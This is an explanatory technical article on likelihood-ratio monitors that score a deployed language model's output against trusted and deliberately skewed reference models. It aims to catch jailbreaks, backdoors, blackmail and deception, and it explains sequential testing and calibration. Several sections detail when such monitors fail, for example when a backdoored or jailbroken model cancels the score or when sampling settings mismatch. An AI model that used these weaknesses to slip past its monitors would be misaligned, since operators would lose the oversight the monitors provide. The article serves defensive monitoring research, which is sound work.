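# Likelihood ratios against reference models as monitors for unwanted AI behavior

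## What a likelihood-ratio monitor measures

A likelihood-ratio monitor checks a deployed language model's output by comparing the probability that model gives to a text with the probability a second model gives to the same text. The deployed model is called the *monitored model*, and the second is called a *reference model*. The monitor reduces the comparison to one number per text, and an operator sets the threshold above which a text counts as suspect.

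Developers use monitors because training does not remove every unwanted behavior. A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. A *backdoor* is a behavior that a model learns from tampered training data and shows when its input contains a trigger. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) also covers blackmail threats and deception of users, and notes that many such failures occur in situations quite unlike the training data. A likelihood ratio is one candidate for catching them. In classical statistics, it is the best possible test between two distributions that are known exactly.

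### From token probabilities to a ratio

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, given everything before it. The software draws one token, appends it and repeats the step. The same model can also score a text that already exists, whoever wrote it: at each position, the software looks up the probability of the token that actually stands there. The probability of the whole text is the product of these values:

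p(text) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

When the text is an answer to a prompt, the probability of each answer token is conditioned on the prompt and the answer tokens before it, and the product includes only the answer tokens.

A product of several hundred numbers below one soon becomes too small for a computer to store. Logarithms solve this, since the log of a product is the sum of the logs. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which compares aligned and misaligned models, scores each answer in this way, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens. The *log-likelihood ratio* is the log-probability of a text under one model minus its log-probability under another. Because both terms are sums over the same tokens, the difference is a sum too, and Kulynych and Asoodeh (2026), in *Integral Probability Boundaries*, compute it token by token:

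log-likelihood ratio = sum over tokens of [log p under model A − log p under model B]

A log-likelihood ratio of zero means the two models give the text equal probability. With natural logarithms, a ratio of 2.3 means model A gives the text about ten times the probability that model B does.

This example uses a four-token text and two models. Model A is a *skewed reference*, a reference model that someone has deliberately trained, edited or prompted to show the unwanted behavior. Model B, the comparison model, is an ordinary model.

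| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed reference | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 0.042 |
| Comparison model | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.0024 |
| Ratio | 1 | 1 | 15 | 1.17 | 17.5 |
| Log of the ratio | 0 | 0 | 2.71 | 0.15 | 2.86 |

The text is 17.5 times as probable under the skewed reference, and the third token accounts for about 95% of the log-likelihood ratio. The first two tokens contribute nothing because their probabilities are the same under both models, and this would be true even if those probabilities were one in a million. This cancellation is the main reason to use a second model. An odd surname or a line of code lowers both log-probabilities, and to the extent that it lowers them equally, the effect cancels out of the score.

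A weakness of the sum is that it grows with length. If the skewed reference gives each of a hundred tokens 3% more probability than the comparison model does, the total is 2.96, slightly above the score in the table, although no single token stands out. For answers of up to 512 tokens, Kulynych and Asoodeh clip the sum at plus or minus 50 before converting it back into a ratio, to keep the arithmetic stable.

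Dividing by the number of tokens removes the dependence on length, but it can hide a large difference on a few tokens in a long answer. If the four tokens appear in an answer of 400 on which the models otherwise agree, the average falls to 0.007. Feng and colleagues found this dilution with a score based on one model. The score worked well on flattering replies, where many tokens were surprising, and poorly on false reports about function calls (requests from the model to outside software), where only a few were. A third option is to judge each token separately. The backdoor defense in *CLEANGEN* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) flags any token whose probability ratio reaches 20, so a ratio of 15 like the one in the table would pass.

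### Three designs

Researchers use different pairs of models in the ratio, and the meaning of a high score depends on the pair. Besides the monitored model and the skewed reference, the designs use a *trusted reference*, a model that the operator assumes lacks the unwanted behavior.

**Monitored minus trusted.** CleanGen scores each token by dividing its probability under the possibly backdoored model by its probability under a reference model that the same attacker has not tampered with. The operator needs no example of the bad behavior, which helps when nobody knows what an attacker has planted. But any disagreement between the two models affects the score. CleanGen's reference model is less capable than the monitored model, so a correct answer that only the stronger model could give may also raise the score.

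*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) tests a likelihood ratio on jailbreaks. The monitored model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, and the skewed reference is a copy that further training has stopped from refusing harmful requests. The score is a text's log-probability under the copy minus its log-probability under the original, computed once for the prompt and once for the generated answer. A high score means that the text is more probable under the copy than under the original. The paper's theory treats a model as a mixture of components, some safe and some unsafe. If a text is much more probable under the unsafe component than under the whole mixture, the model has probably switched to that component. Nobody can isolate the unsafe component directly, so the copy stands in for it.

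With the **skewed minus trusted** score, the monitored model only supplies the text, and two other models score it. A high score means the text is more typical of a misbehaving model than of a well-behaved one. The score would be the same if a person had written the text.

The four-token example shows how much these designs can differ. Suppose the trusted reference has the same probabilities as the comparison model. In the first case, the monitored model is sound and has those probabilities too, so the third token was an unlucky draw with a chance of one in fifty. In the second case, a backdoor has raised the monitored model's probability for that token from 0.02 to 0.30 and changed nothing else.

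| Log-likelihood ratio | Sound model, unlucky draw | Backdoored model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored minus trusted | 0 | 2.71 |
| Skewed minus monitored | 2.86 | 0.15 |
| Skewed minus trusted | 2.86 | 2.86 |

The skewed-minus-monitored score nearly vanishes once the monitored model has acquired the bad behavior, because that model's own high probability for the text cancels the skewed reference's. This follows from the formula. The score therefore suits output that is out of character for the model, but not a model for which misbehavior has become normal. A successful jailbreak may cause the same problem, because the monitored model gives the harmful answer a high probability when the jailbreak prompt is part of the context. Monitored minus trusted fails when a sound model happens to produce a bad token, since both the model and the trusted reference gave that token a low probability. Skewed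 minus trusted keeps its score in both cases, provided that the backdoor trigger or jailbreak does not also work on the trusted reference.

### Thresholds and error rates

To turn scores into alarms, the operator chooses a *threshold* and flags every text that scores above it. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless texts that the monitor flags, and *recall*, or the true positive rate, is the share of bad texts that it flags. Feng and colleagues score a collection of safe conversations, set the threshold at the value that only 1% of them exceed, and then measure the share of unsafe conversations that exceed it, which is the recall at a 1% false positive rate. Even this rate would give a busy service ten thousand false alarms for every million harmless conversations.

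Raising the threshold lowers both recall and the false positive rate. *Beyond the Kullback--Leibler divergence* (2026) illustrates this with searches for faint signals in cosmological data. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false positive rate at every threshold. The area under it, the *AUROC*, equals the chance that a randomly drawn bad text scores higher than a randomly drawn harmless one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 when every bad text scores higher than every harmless one.

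AUROC can overstate how useful a monitor is. If one harmless text in ten scores above every bad text and the other nine score below all of them, the AUROC is 0.9, yet a threshold strict enough for a 1% false positive rate catches no bad texts. For a monitor that runs on all of a model's traffic, recall at a low false positive rate is more informative.

### Access and running cost

The monitor needs the probability of each token under both models, which outsiders often cannot get for closed models. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) surveys what companies return through their APIs. OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens per position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 give at most five, and only in some configurations. Google withdrew log-probabilities from Gemini starting with version 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic has never offered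 them for Claude.

A reference model also has to score text that another model wrote, which requires more access than getting log-probabilities for its own output. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) found that some closed APIs return log-probabilities for the tokens they generate but not for text that the user supplies. In practice, a closed model's developer can run any of the three designs, but an outsider who wants to check the model is mostly limited to the skewed-minus-trusted design, using two open models.

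Both models should split text into tokens in the same way, because otherwise the ratio can be extreme for reasons unrelated to behavior. *Cross-Tokenizer Likelihood Scoring Algorithms for Language Model Distillation* (Phan, Khisti and Ullrich, 2025) gives an example. Llama 3 has a single token for "122", so after the input "111+11=12" it never produces "2" as the next token. A text that continued with that digit would have contained the token "122" instead. A model that reads text byte by byte can give the "2" a high probability, which makes the ratio at that position extreme.

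There are several ways around a mismatch, at different prices:

- The cheapest is to avoid it. CleanGen builds its reference from a base model with the same tokenizer, and a skewed copy of the monitored model normally keeps the original's tokenizer.
- An operator can compare the two models over longer stretches. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (2026) lines up Llama-3.1 and Qwen3.5 at the bytes where a token begins under both tokenizers, and log-probabilities can be added up between such points.
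- For an average over a whole text, *TokEval* (2026) recommends dividing by the number of bytes instead of the number of tokens.
- Exact conversion from one tokenizer to another is possible. Phan and colleagues do it cheaply when one vocabulary is a subset of the other. Their exact method for arbitrary pairs takes heavy computation, so they add a faster approximation. *TokSuite* (2025) tried an earlier conversion to exact byte-level probabilities, which took several hours on 40 examples where ordinary scoring took minutes.

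The computing requirements are more modest. Generating an answer takes one pass through the network per token, but scoring a finished answer takes a single pass over the prompt and answer together. Kulynych and Asoodeh obtain the second model's values this way. If the operator records the monitored model's probabilities during generation, the two designs that include that model need one extra pass, and skewed minus trusted needs two.

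Checking during generation takes longer, since a flagged token has to be replaced before the answer continues. CleanGen has the monitored model generate four tokens, scores all four in one pass of the reference model, then goes back to the first suspicious token and replaces it with the reference model's token. Li and colleagues found that generation took 1.19 to 1.5 times as long with CleanGen as without it, and 1.3 times as long on average.

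The software and numerical precision used to serve a model change its probabilities, so if an operator compresses the reference to save money, part of the monitor's score may reflect the compression. Kulynych and Asoodeh compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with copies of itself and used the likelihood ratios to bound how far any measure of its behavior could shift. The bounds stayed fairly narrow when they changed only the serving software, but became loose when they stored the weights at lower precision.

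### How it differs from other monitors

A *safety classifier*, or guard model, learns from labeled examples and returns a probability that a conversation is unsafe. Feng and colleagues trained theirs on about 85,000 conversations labeled safe or unsafe. A likelihood ratio instead measures how much better one model predicts the text than another, and is linked to harm only through the choice of models. Training a skewed reference model still requires samples of the unwanted behavior.

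A *perplexity filter* uses only one model. *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token, so it is high when the model predicts a text badly. In the four-token example, the comparison model has a perplexity of about 4.5, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among four or five equally likely tokens. If the third token were a rare surname to which both models gave probability 0.02, the comparison model's perplexity would still be about 4.5, but the likelihood ratio would drop from 17.5 to 1.17.

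In computer security, *Beyond Heavy Log Curation* (2026) uses such a filter to flag log entries whose perplexity exceeds a threshold, assuming that attacks leave traces unlike normal activity. However, unfamiliar activity can be harmless. *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?* (2026) applies a closely related score to records of employees' activity and warns that a high value does not necessarily mean malicious intent.

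The reverse error matters more for a model that checks itself. According to *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* (2026), a monitor built on a model's own log-probability and uncertainty cannot react to a token the model is confident in, whether the token is right or wrong. In a test on artificial token streams, one such monitor raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams but only 42% of those that imitated a model stuck in confident repetition. The streams were designed to isolate this mechanism, so the percentages are weak evidence about real traffic. A second model can get around the problem. If the monitored model gives a bad token a probability of 0.98 and a trusted reference model gives it 0.02, the likelihood ratio is 49.

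A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers that pass between its layers while it processes text. In *Blink of an eye*, Li and colleagues compare their ratio with a probe. Other activation monitors need no examples of bad behavior. Feng and colleagues, for example, record the activations that safe conversations produce and measure how far a new conversation's activations lie from them. A probe on the monitored model's own activations avoids the need for a second large model, but it requires access to those activations. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that no leading company's API provides this access. Outsiders can therefore build probes only for models whose weights are public.

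## When the likelihood ratio is the best test

The main argument for the likelihood ratio over other scores is a theorem now called the Neyman–Pearson lemma. In *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1933), the statisticians Neyman and Pearson proved that when an observation comes from one of two known distributions, the test that makes the fewest errors is a threshold on the ratio of the two probabilities.

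### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose that every text comes either from a harmless distribution g or from a bad distribution q, and that the monitor can compute any text's probability under both. A test is then a list of texts to flag, and the best test has the highest recall among all tests with the same false positive rate. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this test flags the texts for which q(text)/g(text) exceeds some cutoff k.

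As an example, take a model that can give only four answers, and an operator who accepts false alarms on 5% of harmless answers.

| Answer | Probability under g | Probability under q | Ratio q/g |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.20 | 20 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.40 | 10 |
| C | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.92 | 0.39 | 0.42 |

The ratio test flags A and B, which uses up the 5% and catches 60% of bad answers. A perplexity filter based on g flags the rarest answers first. Flagging A and C uses four of its five percentage points, so it can flag B only one time in four, and it catches 31%. A filter that starts with the most probable answers under q flags B and then turns to D. D is so common among harmless answers that the filter can flag it only about once in 92 times with the last percentage point, and it catches 40%. Kulynych and Asoodeh solve a problem of the same form by treating it as packing a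 knapsack, where the best packing begins with the items that have the most value per unit of space.

To prove this, let R be the ratio test's list and S any other list with the same false positive rate, and set aside the texts that are on both. R and S have the same total probability under g, so the texts left in R and the texts left in S do too. Every text left in R has a ratio above k, so together these texts are at least k times as probable under q as under g. Every text left in S has a ratio of k or less, so together those texts are at most k times as probable under q as under g. The texts left in R are therefore at least as probable under q as the texts left in S. Putting the shared texts back adds the same probability to both lists, so R catches at least as many bad texts as S.

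In Kulynych and Asoodeh's version of the result, no function that gives a text a value between 0 and 1 can have an ROC curve above that of the ratio test. This applies to safety classifiers, language models acting as judges and human readers, provided that they see only the text. It also applies to a probe that reads a fixed model's activations on that text. Gao (2026) points out in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that such activations are a function of the input, so they add no information to it, although they may make the information easier to use.

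When both distributions are known, Kulynych and Asoodeh's algorithm can estimate this limit without any bad texts. It draws n texts from the harmless distribution, computes the ratio for each and sorts them from highest to lowest. Flagging the top k texts gives a false positive rate of k/n, and the sum of their ratios divided by n estimates the recall. The bound on the estimate's error grows in proportion to the largest possible ratio, which can be enormous for long texts.

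Even the best possible test can be weak. Kulynych and Asoodeh work out the limit for a system that draws N answers from a model and returns the one a reward function ranks highest. If a detector flags a share α of the model's ordinary answers, it can flag at most 1 − (1 − α)^N of the selected ones. If an attacker draws ten answers and keeps the most harmful, a detector that flags 1% of ordinary answers can catch at most 9.6% of the attacker's picks, whatever method it uses. With a hundred draws, the limit rises to 63%.

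### What the lemma assumes

Neyman and Pearson proved the result for *simple* hypotheses, which fix the probability of every possible observation. An example is the hypothesis that a text comes from one particular skewed reference. The hypothesis that the model is deceiving the user is *composite*, meaning that it covers many possible distributions, because each way of deceiving has its own.

There may be no best test against a composite alternative. In one of Neyman and Pearson's examples, the observations follow a normal distribution with a known spread, and the question is whether its mean has a certain value. If the only alternatives are higher means, rejecting when the sample average is high is the best test against all of them. If the mean could also be lower, no single test is best, because a test for high averages is useless against lower means. Similarly, a reference trained on blackmail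 may give an excellent test for that kind of blackmail, but the lemma doesn't guarantee that the test will work well on flattery. An operator could take a weighted average of the distributions for each kind of misbehavior, which produces a single q again. The resulting test has the best average recall for those weights, but not necessarily the best recall for each kind.

Another of their examples shows how using a different score can miss more cases. The task is to test whether a population is more spread out than expected when its mean is known. With five observations and a 1% false positive rate, the best test misses 42% of the cases in which the true spread is double the expected one. A test based on the sample variance, which ignores the known mean, misses 49%.

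The lemma also requires that the text come from one of the two distributions. An email that a user pasted in, or a kind of misbehavior that the skewed reference never learned, comes from a third source, and the lemma doesn't guarantee how the ratio will rank it. The two language models also only approximate g and q, and their errors directly affect the score.

### The average score

The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* of g from q, written KL(g‖q), is the average of log(g/q) on text drawn from g. It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. The monitor's score is log(q/g), the same quantity with its sign reversed, so its averages are:

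on text from g: average of log(q/g) = −KL(g‖q)

on text from q: average of log(q/g) = KL(q‖g)

In the four-answer example, the average score is −0.70 on harmless answers and 1.17 on bad ones.

The score therefore tends to fall on harmless text and rise on bad text as tokens accumulate. Long answers are easier to classify than short ones, as long as the two models keep assigning different probabilities to the tokens.

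The KL divergence is an average log-likelihood ratio, so it is a poor guide to the rare, extreme scores that matter at a low false positive rate. Kulynych and Asoodeh compare their exact limit on recall for best-of-N selection with an older bound derived from the KL divergence. For ten draws and a detector that flags 1% of ordinary answers, the older bound allows a recall of up to 85%, while the exact limit is 9.6%.

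### A model that is only partly bad

In the mixture that Li and colleagues use in *Blink of an eye*, let p be the monitored model, g its safe component, q its bad component and w the share of its answers that come from q:

p(text) = w × q(text) + (1 − w) × g(text)

The first term is the bad component's contribution to the text's total probability. Dividing it by the total gives the probability that this particular text came from the bad component:

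probability that the text is bad = w × q(text) / p(text)

Since a probability cannot exceed 1, the ratio q/p cannot exceed 1/w. If one answer in a thousand is bad, w is 0.001 and the ratio is at most 1,000. A ratio of 500 then means the answer has a 50% chance of being bad.

Although q/p has this ceiling, it ranks texts in the same order as the ideal ratio q/g. If r = q/g, then q/p = r / (wr + 1 − w), which increases with r. With a perfect q, the skewed-minus-monitored score is therefore an optimal test for separating a model's bad answers from its good ones, as long as w is constant and the threshold is below 1/w.

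The ceiling also affects how the score changes within an answer. Suppose w is 0.001 and each of the first five tokens is ten times as probable under the bad component as under the harmless one.

| Tokens so far | q/g | q/p | Factor added to q/p by the last token | Probability that the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 2 | 100 | 91 | 9.2 | 9% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 500 | 5.5 | 50% |
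| 4 | 10,000 | 909 | 1.8 | 91% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 990 | 1.09 | 99% |

By the fifth token, the monitored model has in effect switched to the bad component, and its predictions nearly match those of the skewed reference. Further tokens add almost nothing to q/p, however harmful they are. In Li and colleagues' account of jailbreaks, the switch happens within the first few tokens, because a safe answer opens with a refusal. The detector they built on this idea caught few jailbreaks.

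The share w also depends on the prompt. A successful jailbreak can raise it close to 1, and then the ratio can hardly rise.

### When the monitored model is the denominator

The ceiling of 1/w assumes that the skewed reference is exactly the bad component. A looser limit holds for any skewed reference. On text sampled from p, the average of q/p is at most 1, because weighting each ratio by p(text) cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of q(text). If more than a share α of the texts had a ratio of 1/α or higher, those texts alone would push the average above 1. Therefore:

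chance that q/p reaches 1/α ≤ α, for text sampled from p

A threshold of 100 flags at most 1% of the monitored model's answers, and a threshold of 1,000 at most 0.1%.

For a sound model, this guarantee limits false alarms. But the derivation holds equally for an unsound model, so it also limits how much misbehavior the skewed-minus-monitored design can catch. This limit is an inference from the formula, not an experimental result. Even a model that misbehaves in every answer will trip a threshold of 100 at most 1% of the time. If only a share w of the answers is bad, a threshold of 1/α catches at most α/w of the bad ones. For example, if a model misbehaves in one answer out of ten, a threshold of 1,000 catches at most 1% of the bad answers.

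The bound does not apply to thresholds below 1, where the log-likelihood ratio is negative. An operator may well end up with such a threshold, because the log-likelihood ratio on a sound model's answers averages minus a KL divergence. A threshold that only 1% of harmless answers exceed might be −15 on the log scale. If the model later turned into a copy of the skewed reference, every answer would score 0 and set off the alarm. The difficulty with negative thresholds is that they depend on answer length, because a harmless answer's score tends to keep falling as the answer grows.

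The bound also applies only when the text was sampled from the same probabilities used in the denominator. It does not cover user-written prompts, or answers that the monitor rescores with the jailbreak or trigger removed from the context. It also does not cover answers generated at a low temperature, which makes likely tokens even more likely, if the monitor scores them with the unadjusted probabilities.

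In the monitored-minus-trusted design, the trusted reference is the denominator, and the same inequality helps the operator. If the monitored model is identical to the trusted one, the ratio reaches 1/α with probability at most α. This limit doesn't apply if the monitored model has changed.

### Base rates

The lemma determines the order in which to flag texts, but not where to stop. That depends partly on how common bad texts are. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

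odds that the text is bad = prior odds × q(text)/g(text)

Suppose there is one bad answer for every 10,000 harmless ones. A q/g ratio of 1,000 then gives odds of 1 to 10 that the answer is bad, a probability of about 9%. Even odds require a ratio of 10,000, and a 99% probability requires 990,000. If the score is q/p instead, a value of 1,000 means a probability of 10%, and the highest possible value is 10,001.

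At the same base rate, a monitor that catches every bad answer but has a 1% false positive rate raises about a hundred false alarms for each bad answer.

The threshold also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Neyman and Pearson compare the choice to a court's, which can convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one, and write that the balance "must be left to the investigator". If the operator can put numbers on the harms, the rule is to flag a text when the odds that it is bad exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000 and a miss that does 10,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the right threshold for q/g is 1. But for a failure that nobody has yet observed, the prior odds are a guess.

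### Checking while the text appears

An alarm raised after the last token may come too late to prevent harm, so an operator may prefer to check the score as the model writes. Repeated checks produce more false alarms. Gao calculates the effect for a monitor that wrongly flags 5% of harmless cases at each check. If the checks are independent, the monitor flags 23% of harmless cases over five checks, 40% over ten and 64% over twenty. If the checks are dependent, the overall rate can be anywhere from 5% to the sum of the separate rates.

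In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald developed the sequential probability ratio test for this situation. It multiplies the running likelihood ratio by the ratio for each new observation. The test raises an alarm and stops if the result reaches an upper limit, clears the text and stops if it falls to a lower limit, and otherwise continues to the next observation. For a 1% false positive rate and 90% recall, the limits are about 90 and 0.1. If a bad answer adds 0.05 per token to the log-likelihood ratio, reaching the upper limit takes about 90 tokens. When observations are independent and both distributions are known, no test with the same error rates needs fewer observations on average. However, tokens in a text are not independent, and a monitor that clears an answer early will miss misbehavior that starts later.

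*Ville's inequality* allows a monitor to keep watching without a lower limit. On text sampled from the denominator model, the running ratio behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because its expected value after the next token equals its current value. A gambler who starts with one dollar has at most a 1% chance of ever holding a hundred. Likewise, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is at most α. The tokens need not be independent, and the operator needs no calibration data.

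*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) proves a sequential counterpart to the Neyman–Pearson lemma. On bad sequences, the logarithm of the exact ratio grows on average at least as fast as that of any other statistic covered by Ville's guarantee. The guarantee also extends the earlier limit on the skewed-minus-monitored design. Even if the monitored model always misbehaves, that design's ratio has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100 during an answer.

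A running ratio reacts slowly when misbehavior starts late. If 200 harmless tokens have brought the log-likelihood ratio down to −10, the bad tokens must first make up that loss. The *cumulative sum* (CUSUM) test, which E. S. Page published in 1954, avoids this by never letting the score fall below zero:

new score = max(0, old score + log-likelihood ratio of the new token)

The monitor raises an alarm when the score reaches a set threshold, and the last point where the score was zero is an estimate of where the misbehavior began. However, Ville's guarantee no longer holds, because the score keeps restarting from zero. On an endless harmless text, it will eventually cross the threshold by chance.

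Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, apply CUSUM to jailbreaks in which an algorithm adds an optimized suffix to a harmful request. They add up the entropy of one model's predictions, a measure of its uncertainty about the next token, instead of a likelihood ratio. They tested the method on 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts, chosen so that perplexity would not separate the two groups. With LLaMA-2-7B, CUSUM had an AUROC of 0.88, against 0.46 for perplexity. CUSUM also raised 79.6% of its alarms inside the suffix, compared with 17% to 46% for perplexity measured over short windows. This is good evidence that CUSUM can find where an attack begins, but it is not evidence for likelihood ratios, because the method uses only one model.

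### Sequential tests and simple thresholds

Other sequential monitoring tests also use scores that are not text probabilities. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) looks for changes in a model since an earlier audit. The test sends the same prompts to the old and new versions and scores each answer for a behavior such as toxicity. A small neural network then bets on differences between the two sets of scores. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy makes money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching 20 times the original stake is at most 5%. Reaching that amount therefore counts as evidence of a change. The auditor can also set a tolerance so that the test ignores small changes.

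Richter and colleagues fine-tuned three open models to remove their safety training and saved ten altered versions of each. With up to 2,000 samples per run, the test detected even the Llama 3 versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs. Detecting more heavily altered versions took fewer samples. The false positive rate stayed below 5%. Because the test uses only the model's answers, an outsider can run it through an API. It can use hundreds of answers to show that a model's behavior has changed, but it cannot identify which individual answers are bad.

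Sadhuka and colleagues monitor individual runs of AI agents on multi-step tasks. A second model, the verifier, scores each step. Their method uses a few hundred labeled runs to estimate a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more typical a sequence of scores is of failed runs than of successful ones. Ville's guarantee can fail when the ratios are estimated, and a threshold based on a variant of it exceeded the permitted false alarm rate on two of the three datasets in their main comparison. They therefore set the threshold using the highest ratio reached in each successful calibration run. On a question-answering dataset with a permitted false alarm rate of 40%, this caught 78% of failed runs, while a threshold on the verifier's raw scores, calibrated in the same way, caught 36%.

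Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, found simple thresholds much more competitive. They calibrated one fixed threshold on the verifier's score and compared it with Sadhuka and colleagues' sequential test on mathematical reasoning and harmful conversations. The two methods caught broadly similar shares of failures, with the sequential test doing better on one set of harmful conversations and the simple threshold on another. The simple threshold also raised alarms earlier, about halfway through a wrong mathematical solution, whereas Sadhuka and colleagues had found their own method faster. Part of this disagreement may arise because Schirmer and colleagues average delay only over the failures a monitor catches, which makes a monitor look slower if it also catches difficult cases late.

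Detection depended heavily on the quality of the signal in Schirmer and colleagues' experiments. When they replaced the verifier with the generating model's own token log-probabilities, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to about 50%, at a permitted false alarm rate of about 30%.

Neither study tests a ratio between two language models' probabilities for the same text. Such a monitor requires less estimation because both probabilities can be computed directly from the models, so Ville's guarantee holds exactly for text sampled from the denominator model. The guarantee may not hold for harmless text in general, so an operator who wants a known false positive rate on real traffic still has to calibrate the monitor.

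According to Gao, an operator needs at least 59 independent harmless cases to be 95% confident that a calibrated threshold keeps the false alarm rate to 5%. The same formula gives 299 cases for a limit of 1%. The calibration cases must also resemble the traffic that the monitor will run on. Gao tested activation monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. Thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20%.

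## Estimating the ratio from two imperfect models

The Neyman–Pearson lemma assumes that both distributions are known, but nobody knows the true distribution of either deceptive or harmless answers. An operator must estimate the ratio from samples of each, or from language models trained on such samples. Statisticians call this *density-ratio estimation*, where a density is the counterpart of a probability for continuous data.

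### Two models or one classifier

The obvious way to estimate the ratio is to fit one model to each set of samples and divide one estimated density by the other. A likelihood-ratio monitor does this with two language models. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2010) warn in *Density Ratio Estimation* that this method is unreliable for data with many dimensions, because dividing by an estimated quantity can magnify its error. Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009) say in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing* that estimating a density is often harder than the task it is meant to serve, and so is better avoided.

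A classifier avoids it. Take equally many samples from the bad distribution q and the harmless distribution g, and train a classifier to output the probability c that a text came from q. Among all copies of a given text in the pool, the share from q is q/(q + g). If c matches this share, then:

c / (1 − c) = q(text) / g(text)

In the earlier four-answer example, answer B has a probability of 0.40 under q and 0.04 under g. A thousand bad samples from q contain about 400 copies of B, and a thousand harmless samples from g contain about 40, so c is 400/440, or 0.909, and c/(1 − c) is 10, the correct ratio. This calculation doesn't require the values 0.40 and 0.04. If B were a hundred times rarer in both sets, c would be the same. With ten times as many harmless samples as bad ones, c falls to 0.5, and the operator corrects for this by multiplying c/(1 − c) by 10.

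A safety classifier trained on labeled conversations therefore also estimates the likelihood ratio between the unsafe and safe conversations in its training set.

Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2012), in *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, give the proof for classifiers trained with the *logistic loss*, which is minus the log of the probability given to the correct label. With unlimited data and a flexible enough classifier, the classifier that minimizes this loss gives the true log ratio, provided that g gives some probability to everything q can produce. They use this to learn an unknown density by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise with a known density, then multiplying the ratio by the noise density. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training has to force the model's probabilities to sum to one,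 because a model could otherwise improve its score without limit by inflating every value. Their method doesn't need this constraint, because inflated values make the classifier label noise as data, which raises the loss.

A classifier needs only texts, so it also works for closed models that return no log-probabilities. According to Sugiyama and colleagues' 2010 review, logistic regression has the smallest large-sample variance within a class of estimators if the classifier has the right form. In practice it usually doesn't, and in that case they prefer *ratio matching*, which fits a function directly to the ratio.

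Two language models are the better choice for deciding which of two models produced a text, because the models are then the distributions themselves and the ratio is exact. Kulynych and Asoodeh rely on this when they compare two versions of one model. Two models also give a score for every token, and their general training may make up for a shortage of bad examples. The statisticians' warnings predate large language models, which learn from far more data than the density estimators of that time. But when the models stand in for "harmful" and "harmless" text in general, their errors still affect the score.

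### Where the errors come from

Define a model's error on a text as its log-probability minus the true one. Then:

estimated log-likelihood ratio = true log-likelihood ratio + error of model A − error of model B

Rare tokens can cause large errors in the ratio. Suppose a token has a true probability of 0.0001 in harmless text, but the trusted reference gives it 0.001. This tenfold error adds less than 0.001 to the reference's average training loss at that position, so training does little to correct it. Yet if the other model gives the token 0.3, the ratio falls from 3,000 to 300. A monitor looks for tokens that are rare in harmless text, so it depends on the probabilities that training constrains least.

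If one model is a fine-tuned copy of the other, the two probably share many of their errors, which can cancel in the ratio. Suppose that each model's error in the log-probability of an answer has a standard deviation of 2 nats. If the errors are independent, their difference has a standard deviation of 2.8, enough to change the ratio by a factor of 17. If they have a correlation of 0.95, the standard deviation falls to 0.63, which changes the ratio by a factor of less than 2. The correlation of 0.95 is an assumption, and fine-tuning adds artefacts of its own that do not cancel.

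**Near-zero probabilities** can make the result depend almost entirely on one token. A token with a probability of one in a billion under the denominator model and 0.5 under the numerator model adds about 20 to the log-likelihood ratio, as much as 200 tokens that contribute 0.1 each. The operator can cap each token's contribution, but this also weakens the evidence from tokens that do indicate misbehavior.

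Sampling settings can make the distribution that produced the text differ from the one the monitor uses to score it. Suppose the monitored model gives three candidate tokens probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares and rescales these values, so it draws the tokens with probabilities of 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. Suppose also that the skewed reference gives them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. If the monitor uses the unadjusted probabilities, the ratio of skewed to monitored averages 1.15 per token, but Ville's inequality requires an average of at most 1. After 50 such tokens, the average cumulative ratio is about 1,200, so a threshold of 100 no longer limits false alarms to 1%, even though the model is sound. *Top-p sampling*, which discards the least likely tokens at each step, creates the same kind of mismatch. To restore the guarantee, the monitor must use the software's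 actual sampling probabilities in the denominator.

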